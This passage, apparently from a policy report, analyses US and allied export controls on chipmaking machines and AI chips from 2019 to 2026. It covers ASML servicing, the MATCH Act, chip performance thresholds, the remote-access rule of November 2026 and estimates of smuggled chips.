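Ownership also doesn't show who is using a chip. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing capacity. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that its competitor xAI had built for itself. The chips kept the same location and owner but began to serve a different AI developer. Cloud companies' contracts and bills could show such a change, and might also show how much capacity each customer used. Inspectors would need information about the computing work itself to tell whether a customer was training a new model or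 running an existing one.

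## Controls on chipmaking machines: the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, 2019 to 2026

The United States can stop NVIDIA's exports on its own, but it needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to keep chipmaking machines out of China. Since 2019 it has persuaded both governments to restrict more and more of what their companies sell. ASML says it has shipped no EUV machines to China. But Chinese fabs have bought hundreds of its older DUV machines and now use some of them to print AI chips.

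### From one machine to a general policy

In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first delivery of an EUV machine to China. American officials could not legally stop it themselves, because US law covered a foreign product if American parts made up more than a certain share of its value, normally 25% for goods going to China, and this machine fell below the threshold. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, recounts how Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, took the matter to the Dutch prime minister instead. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

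This was a simple case because only one company made such machines and only one government had to agree. China could still buy everything else. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* finds little evidence that the US government then had a systematic plan for holding back Chinese chipmaking.

The US rules of October 2022 barred American companies from supplying or servicing machines in Chinese fabs that made chips beyond a set limit, which was roughly the 14 to 16 nm node for processors, with similar limits for memory. Because the ban covered servicing, it also threatened existing production. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the United States also cut off Chinese toolmakers from American components.

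These rules didn't cover most machines from the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding. SemiAnalysis described it as still verbal and, for lithography, limited to immersion DUV machines. Each government then wrote its own rules. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's best immersion machines in September.

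In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over shipments of two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both in September 2024. China's commerce ministry protested, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said it was getting harder to argue that the American campaign was about national security, according to Evertiq's *China 'dissatisfied' with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*. Washington issued another round of rules in December 2024 and has not substantially updated its controls on machines since, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

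### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. For a DUV machine that ASML builds in Veldhoven, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. ASML builds the machine in the Netherlands and ships it from there, so ordinary US export law doesn't cover it.
2. American parts can still bring it under US law if their share of its value is high enough. The United States can lower this threshold to zero for particular goods, and then a single controlled American part is enough.
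3. If the American parts don't suffice, the foreign direct product rule may. It covers goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also covers goods from a plant whose main equipment is itself such a product.
4. A lithography machine contains many chips, and almost every chipmaker in the world uses American design software or American machines. The United States can therefore claim authority over the whole machine because of the chips inside it.
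5. The rule applies only to the kinds of goods, destinations and buyers that US officials have specified, such as a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips.
6. If the machine meets these conditions, ASML needs a licence from the US Commerce Department even if the Dutch government has already approved the sale. Under a "policy of denial" the department refuses. Under a "presumption of denial" it normally refuses, but the applicant can argue for an exception.

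The United States used a version of this rule against Huawei in 2020. TSMC then stopped making chips for Huawei, although Taiwan had not banned the business. ASML would probably obey too, because it needs American parts, above all the light sources from Cymer. ChinaTalk lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology among the possible penalties for disobeying.

Cutting ASML off from American technology would be hard to justify, because it would also stop the supply of EUV machines to Intel and to TSMC's fabs in Arizona. Fines are a more credible threat, and so are restrictions on the parts that go into machines for China.

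### What China bought in the gaps

Chinese companies imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), which takes the number from the US House Select Committee on the CCP. That number probably covers only immersion machines, since ASML sells several hundred DUV machines of all kinds in a year. The committee found in its own report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, that more than half of ASML's immersion machines went to China in 2024.

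The buying continued after that. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs in late 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. If the estimate is right, more than half of the machines arrived after the Dutch licences took effect.

This was possible because the Dutch rules depended on both the machine's model and the buyer. ASML needed a licence to sell its more advanced immersion machines to certain Chinese companies, but it could still supply others. A company could also order a machine for an older plant and later move it to a more advanced plant. The models differ mainly in speed and in how accurately they line up successive exposures. An older model can still print 7 nm chips by multipatterning, but with more waste.

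SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's AI processors this way. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, and an analyst at the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with these machines. So the controls have made Chinese AI chips more expensive and kept them on an older node, but they haven't kept the number of chips small. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* projects that China's DUV machines will be able to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026.

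Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. Most of this drop comes from growth in sales elsewhere. ASML's sales to China were 9.5 billion euros in 2025, and would be about 8.9 billion in 2026 if they made up 20% of the 44 to 45 billion euros it expects in total.

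### Why servicing may matter more than new sales

If sales of new machines were banned, Chinese fabs could still run the 340 they already have. They have added at least 58 machines a year since the end of 2023. At that rate they would have about 398 a year from now, so a complete sales ban would leave them with 15% fewer machines than they would otherwise have. A ban on servicing would have the same effect in its first year if unserviced machines lost an average of 15% of their output.

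China's stockpiles of chipmaking machines strengthen the case for controlling servicing. CXMT and YMTC, the country's two main memory makers, have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A sales ban would hardly slow them during that time. But someone still has to install and calibrate the stored machines, and the bill now before Congress counts both tasks as servicing.

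American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research can't service machines in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. In April 2024, the United States asked the Dutch to stop ASML's servicing. That August, Bloomberg reported that the Netherlands would let ASML's licences for maintenance and spare parts lapse at the end of the year, at least for its best immersion machines (cited in van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*). But the Dutch still allowed this work in April 2026, according to van Gerven (2026), *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*.

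ASML would also lose less by giving up servicing. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the service revenue at stake at 1 to 1.5 billion dollars, compared with up to 9 billion for all of ASML's Chinese sales. Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* describes a 2024 interview in which Peter Wennink, then about to step down as ASML's chief executive, played down the cost. He said a ban on servicing some of the high-end machines would affect only a few Chinese fabs.

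### How long unserviced machines would last

IO+ claims that yields in Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but it gives no source. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all the machines could be inoperable within a year. An anonymous website about the bill, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, credits a similar estimate to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. However, CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) says only that experts expect China to struggle to keep the machines running, and gives no period. The website's estimate may come from a longer CNAS report on older lithography machines, which was published by December 2025 and summarised by TrendForce.

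An earlier version of the claim appeared in 2024, when Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that SMIC's machines might become inoperable by 2025. ASML continued its servicing, so the prediction was not tested. The original source of the 12-to-18-month figure is unknown, and no public maintenance records or tests seem to support it.

The closest thing to a test of whether Chinese fabs can run without foreign engineers began in October 2022, when American toolmakers had to stop servicing their machines in China's advanced fabs. Four years later, SMIC is still producing AI processors. This is evidence against the idea that a fab stops within a year of losing foreign engineers. It doesn't show that Chinese fabs could manage without ASML, because etching and coating machines such as these are probably easier to maintain than lithography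 machines.

ChinaTalk gives two reasons to expect a slower decline. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service staff in China, and many of them would stay and work for the fabs or for local contractors. Some parts are also available from other suppliers. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, for example, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, but a Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute.

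Withholding parts is therefore likely to be more effective than withdrawing engineers. The lasers come from the United States and Japan and the lenses from Zeiss in Germany, and an engineer who stays behind can't replace either without a supplier. The Dutch government controls only some of these parts, so a servicing ban would need even more governments to cooperate than a sales ban.

### The MATCH Act

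Members of both American parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. It would write controls on chipmaking machines into law and require the administration to bring allies into line. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) set out this timetable:

- Within 60 days of the law taking effect, US officials list the machines and fabs that it covers. They start negotiating with allies at once.
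- Within 150 days, they either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has matching controls or name the countries that don't.
- The administration must then extend American controls to machines from the countries it has named, through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting American components.
- Officials may postpone the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.

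If an ally adopts matching rules later, the administration can lift the American ones. If the ally then weakens its rules, the administration must restore the controls within 60 days. The law would expire after five years.

The bill contains two kinds of control. The first applies throughout China to machines that no Chinese company makes in large numbers and at comparable quality, which is close to the definition of a chokepoint. The second applies to almost anything supplied to a covered fab, including repairs and software updates. Covered fabs are Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, plus all plants owned by certain companies, whatever they produce. The sponsors want to cover whole companies so that a company can't buy machines for an old plant and move them to an advanced one. Existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's memory fab in Xi'an, would be exempt.

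On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 36 to 8 to pass a milder version of the bill, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate's version is closer to the original (Zhang; Amuse on X).

| | House bill as introduced | House committee text | Senate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
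| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Immersion DUV machines covered | All | Those in existing control categories | All |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | SMIC, Huawei and the large memory makers |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, policy of denial |

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to approve. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The negotiators also softened the rules on servicing restricted machines.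 Companies would need American permission instead of facing an outright ban, so the effect of the rules would depend largely on how readily the administration grants licences.

Hindustan Times reports that allies will have eight months to adopt matching rules. That fits either the House committee's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days with the full extension. Chinese fabs would buy about 38 more DUV machines in that time at their recent pace, and they would probably buy faster. The House texts require officials who grant an extension to explain how they will prevent stockpiling.

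### Supporters and opponents

CNAS argues that AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a chipmaking machine keeps making new ones for much longer. Controlling machines should therefore limit China for longer than controlling chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper FD that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Another sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, warns that American toolmakers are losing Chinese sales to competitors from allied countries.

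The Dutch government objects mainly to the way the law would work. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma. The Netherlands wants to keep deciding case by case which machines ASML may sell. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, says he shares the American aim of preventing dangerous misuse of the technology but insists that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them on one another, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026).

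ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. CNAS replies that Chinese engineers already learn from the machines they import and from the people who service them. Both could be right, because a ban would give Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to buy from local toolmakers but would also take away some of what those toolmakers learn from. Hindustan Times describes another risk, which CNAS's answer doesn't address. If ASML left China, a Chinese company could hire its local staff, take the machines apart and study the data in them. By staying, ASML may keep some control over what happens to its machines.

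Sources disagree about who estimated that ASML could lose 14% to 15% of its revenue and 16% to 17% of its operating profit. IO+ attributes the estimate to Dassen, while AlgeriaTech attributes it to Bank of America's analysis of a full ban on immersion machines and services. AlgeriaTech calls it a gross figure, which presumably means it does not count machines ASML could sell to other customers instead.

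A broad ban would also affect chips that have little to do with AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines. It would also have trouble adding memory capacity while the rest of the world is short of memory. The White House has reportedly asked Congress to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips, but that limit is hard to apply to older machines that can print 7 nm chips by multipatterning.

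Amuse on X objects to the fixed deadline. The Dutch could, for example, offer to stop servicing ASML's best machines at a few important Chinese fabs immediately, in return for permission to keep supplying older plants. A president might reasonably prefer this to a broader ban that takes longer to have any effect, but the law might not let him accept it. However, a law would at least make clear to allies what the United States is asking for. CNAS reports that they are confused because Congress wants tighter controls while the administration seems open to business with China.

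### Could an EUV machine reach China unnoticed?

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had asked ASML's executives whether one of its EUV machines might have ended up in China. ASML denied shipping any there. Verdict reported that the Commerce Department wouldn't say whether it had evidence, and that it was unclear what information would settle the matter.

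Smuggling a 180-tonne machine would be extremely difficult, and ASML's engineers would probably notice it was missing at their next service visit. There is no public evidence that anyone has smuggled one, and ASML's denial is plausible.

ASML's denial covers only its own shipments, so a customer could still have resold a machine, or someone could have sent parts of one. Parts are far easier to hide than a complete machine, and China's prototype reportedly draws on the design of older ASML equipment. The American query may have begun with reports about that prototype, though neither side has said so.

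The episode also shows that a machine's maker can know much more about it than a government does. Only ASML seems to have a complete list of where the EUV machines are. There are only a few hundred of them, nearly all in the fabs of five companies, so inspectors could check the serial numbers in person within months if ASML and its customers let them in. Without such a check, an American official who doubts ASML's word has little other evidence, and a Chinese official would have even less reason to trust the company.

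### Who pays for the controls

The United States has no maker of advanced lithography machines, so when ASML loses a sale in China, the Netherlands bears most of the cost, although Cymer and other American suppliers also lose some business. American companies were the first to lose sales of etching and coating machines. They had to leave China's advanced fabs in 2022, while Tokyo Electron could keep working there and compete for their business. An ally that delays its controls keeps its own sales and may gain some from its competitors.

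American toolmakers also profited from the gaps. Moolenaar's committee found that five leading suppliers from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from 9.5 billion dollars in 2022 to 26.2 billion in 2024. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. A strict ban would therefore reduce sales for companies in all three countries. The Dutch loss would be more concentrated, because ASML is by far the largest Dutch company in this industry.

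The allies have agreed most easily when their companies stood to lose little business and no competitor could step in. When the EUV sale was blocked in 2019, ASML lost one order at a time when TSMC and Samsung wanted its machines. DUV machines were a large existing business, and the Netherlands restricted them more slowly and less completely. The Dutch government took almost a year to adopt the American controls on the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, even though American law already covered those sales.

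No government has offered to compensate the companies that lose most. CNAS suggests that the United States restrict its own sales of AI chips to China to show that it will bear costs too, since the Dutch can otherwise ask why ASML should give up revenue from China while NVIDIA is allowed to keep its own. The AI boom makes this a good time for such a bargain, because ASML could probably replace at least some of the lost sales. It has more orders than it can fill, and memory makers outside China need immersion machines as well as EUV ones.

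Sjoerdsma has said that if the bill becomes law, the Netherlands will ask the administration not to enforce it. ASML would probably comply with American rules even if the Dutch government objected, so the United States might get its ban without Dutch consent. But American officials need ASML's service records and the Dutch government's knowledge of ASML's customers to find out whether a machine has moved from an old plant to an advanced one, and the Dutch would have less reason to share these if the United States had just overruled them.

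## Controls on finished chips: thresholds, reversals and leakage

The United States began restricting finished AI chips in October 2022, in the same package of rules as its controls on chipmaking machines. Because the main designers are American, it could do this without any ally's consent. The rules had to define precisely which chips were restricted, and NVIDIA responded to each definition with a chip that fell just outside it. Since 2025 the government has reversed several of its decisions, and an unknown number of banned chips have reached China.

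### How the rules define a controlled chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so TPP corrects for this by multiplying trillions of operations a second by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

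The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. The rules later added memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. The table applies these measures to NVIDIA's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
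| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its link ran at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600. NVIDIA slowed the link to 400 without changing the TPP and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. A slower link matters when thousands of chips work on one model, but good engineers can partly compensate for it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

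A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, replaced link speed with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The new limits took effect on 17 November 2023, under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence if it had any of these:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
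- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more

Exporters also had to notify BIS before sending China somewhat weaker chips, and BIS could then require a licence. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The density limits stop a designer from avoiding the controls by cutting a powerful chip into smaller ones. An eighth of an H100 would have a TPP of about 1,980, well under the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4. To get under the density limits, a designer has to put little computing power on a lot of silicon.

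NVIDIA did this with the H20. It used the H100's 814 mm² die and switched off most of the arithmetic units, which left 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. Its performance density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. NVIDIA could therefore sell the H20 in China without even notifying BIS.

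The new limits did not cover memory bandwidth, and NVIDIA gave the H20 more of it than the H100 has. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read 80 gigabytes of a model from memory, while an H20 takes 20. The H20 is poor for training because it has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it runs finished models well. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). That rule covered memory sold separately, so NVIDIA could keep selling the H20 with its memory attached.

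### The Diffusion Rule

The 2023 rules had extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered most of the world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries could buy as many chips as they wanted. BIS would normally refuse exports to China and the other countries under American arms embargo. Every other country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice as much if its government gave security commitments.

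Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The replacement it promised took 18 months. In the meantime, it was unclear which older requirements still applied. BIS didn't confirm until 31 May 2026 that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries still needed licences (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*).

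### From banning the H20 to licensing the H200

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA by letter that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and link bandwidth. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it couldn't cancel. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August NVIDIA agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. By then Chinese officials were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it, and NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth in the following quarter.

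On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put the decision into effect in January, and also covered AMD's MI325X. BIS would now judge applications case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 limit.

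BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits a seller's shipments to China to half the computing power that it ships to American customers in the same product. The seller must also check who its customers are, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The government's share rose to 25%, which it collects through a tariff on chips entering the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export policy. Since the US constitution forbids taxes on exports, an import tariff is probably safer in court than the H20 arrangement.

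Even with licences, NVIDIA had delivered no H200s by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its companies to use NVIDIA hardware only in their operations abroad. A press column reposted by Head Topics as *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China* claims that NVIDIA said in November it would stop selling H200s to China, but gives no figure for earlier deliveries.

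### Renting chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip can rent time on one in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as direct sales to China fell. Data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, apparently within the law.

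BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November, describing it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Such wording is unusual for an agency's own rule, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes it as a sign of disagreement within the government. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, when BIS published it in the Federal Register. Some press reports gave 16 November, but that was the day the text went on public display.

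The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. TechCrunch calculated that the limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It equals about 330 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would come to 32 million TPP, so a data centre would need a licence if it rented a cluster of that size to a Chinese developer.

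Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- Capacity in linked data centres counts together.
- The rule covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers.
- Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- If a data centre won't explain who its customers are, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

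Data centres may still serve Chinese companies without a licence if they only run systems that recommend products or content, provided that they file a report with BIS.

The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. American companies don't need licences for their own data centres in the five countries, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports contain the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date.

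Finally, the rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule and made it harder for foundries to supply advanced chips to designers that BIS hasn't approved.

BIS may have trouble defending the rule's treatment of rented computing power. It had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS acted.

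BIS now claims that some of this business was illegal all along. The 2023 rules required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS interprets that to include chips in another country if a Chinese company rents more than half of their capacity. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many of them probably did not know they were breaking it.

### How many banned chips reach China

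Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips, meaning those that reach a buyer the rules forbid. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because CNAS had to rely heavily on press reports of individual deals and on its own judgement of how much smuggling those reports missed.

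The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of NVIDIA's banned chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, that was about 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at that rate. This is a minimum, since it counts only deals that reporters could trace, and it falls within CNAS's range.

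Epoch AI's estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents in Chinese hands at the end of 2025 leaves out smuggled chips. If CNAS's central figure is right and most of the smuggled chips were H100s, one year of smuggling added about 14% to that total. At the top of CNAS's range, it would have added a third or more.

Court cases give firmer numbers but cover only what investigators found. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. The Justice Department kept the case sealed until 8 December, the day President Trump approved H200 sales. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over 400 A100s that reached China and later shipments that officers stopped. In February 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore charged three men with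 fraud over servers worth about $390 million.

In the largest American case, in March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro. They alleged that the three had helped divert servers to China through a South-East Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth. The charges don't establish how many of these servers ended up in China.

At 30,000 dollars a chip, the Texas case involved about 5,300 chips, or 4% of CNAS's central estimate for a single year. The New York case could involve ten times as many. Because one prosecution can change the known total this much, court cases are a poor guide to the number of chips smuggled.

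Investigators also tend to learn of a diversion long after the sale. CNAS noted in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. One officer can't inspect hundreds of thousands of chips, so enforcement depends largely on tips, journalists and the sellers' records.

### The Megaspeed dispute

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips, shows how slowly suspicion can lead to action. The Commerce Department says it began investigating in 2024 and that NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025 (Engadget, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). Yet NVIDIA told reporters that October that it had found no sign of diversion. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). American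 companies now need a licence to sell to them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. In a television interview reported by the German investor page *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026), he said other departments had wanted the listing but BIS had the final say. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying Lutnick hadn't wanted to damage relations with China. Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

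It isn't clear from the public evidence what happened to the chips. Some ran in South-East Asian data centres used to train Chinese AI models, and investigators suspect that others went to China. Sending the chips to China would be smuggling, but renting them out abroad may not have been an offence. Before November 2026 most lawyers would probably have called the rentals legal, but BIS's new reading of its 2023 rules could make much of the business a violation. Inspections that found every chip in its declared place would rule out smuggling but wouldn't show who was using the chips.

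### Should the United States sell?

NVIDIA argues that Chinese developers who use its chips will keep writing software for CUDA, and that a ban gives their business to Huawei. Huang said in 2026 that American policy had "already largely backfired" and that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Lutnick made a similar case in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Sales to China also help fund NVIDIA's research.

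Some evidence supports this. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's chips and gave Huawei early access that NVIDIA and AMD didn't get. DeepSeek would have had less reason to do that work if it could have bought all the NVIDIA chips it wanted.

Critics reply that China wants its own chips whatever NVIDIA is allowed to sell. NVIDIA still had about 66% of the Chinese market in 2024, by the broker Bernstein's estimate, and Beijing was already funding domestic replacements. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Chinese officials held back purchases. Beijing can limit imports when they threaten its own chip industry and allow them when its AI developers run short, so it is unlikely to let those developers depend on imported chips for long.

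How much American chips add to China's computing power depends on whether they replace Huawei chips or are bought in addition to them. In 2026 Huawei could sell more AI processors than its suppliers could make, and the price of its main model reportedly rose by about 20%. While demand for Huawei's chips exceeds supply, most H200s sold to China would add to the country's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales much. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so filling those orders would have roughly tripled the capacity that Epoch AI counted in China.

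The critics of sales to China therefore have the better argument for now. Their argument would weaken if Huawei could meet Chinese demand, because a ban would then deny China much less. While memory is scarce, the sales also leave less of it for chips sold to American buyers, because the H200 needs HBM too.

NVIDIA's point about dependence applies better to renting chips than to selling them. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia still gets used to CUDA, but the owner can end the contract and cut off its access, whereas nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. The November rule leaves room for such rentals because BIS reviews licences for rented capacity case by case. But a developer can train a model on rented chips and keep the model after the contract ends.

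### Many small chips and a few large machines

Chip controls tolerate errors poorly because so many chips are made that even a small leakage rate lets through a large number. At the late-2025 rate, chip designers worldwide ship about 18 million H100-equivalents a year. If 1% leaked, that would be 180,000, more than CNAS's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024. By contrast, ASML can build about 65 standard EUV machines a year, so 1% is less than one machine.

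A chip also needs far less from its maker after the sale than an EUV machine does. ASML's engineers visit the machines regularly and would notice if one were missing, but a server can run for years without anyone from NVIDIA seeing it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip controls assume someone can check how buyers use the chips, detect diversion through third countries and stop access through the cloud. The controls provide no means of doing this. BIS now asks exporters and data centres to make these checks, although both earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away.

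Mistakes in chip controls do less lasting damage than mistakes in lithography controls, because chips become obsolete much sooner than lithography machines. Chip controls can also be tightened quickly. The US government imposed the H20 ban with a single letter to NVIDIA, whereas it has spent years negotiating with the Netherlands over DUV machines. But the H20 ban lasted only three months, and foreign governments and companies that have seen such reversals have little reason to plan around the current rule.

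The November rule regulates data centres, so BIS has fewer things to watch than if it tracked individual chips. This helps most with the largest sites, which are hard to hide. But 330 B200s fit in five racks and draw roughly 600 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in a satellite image. An inspector would need the operator's customer records to find a Chinese customer using that much capacity.

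## China's attempt to build its own supply chain

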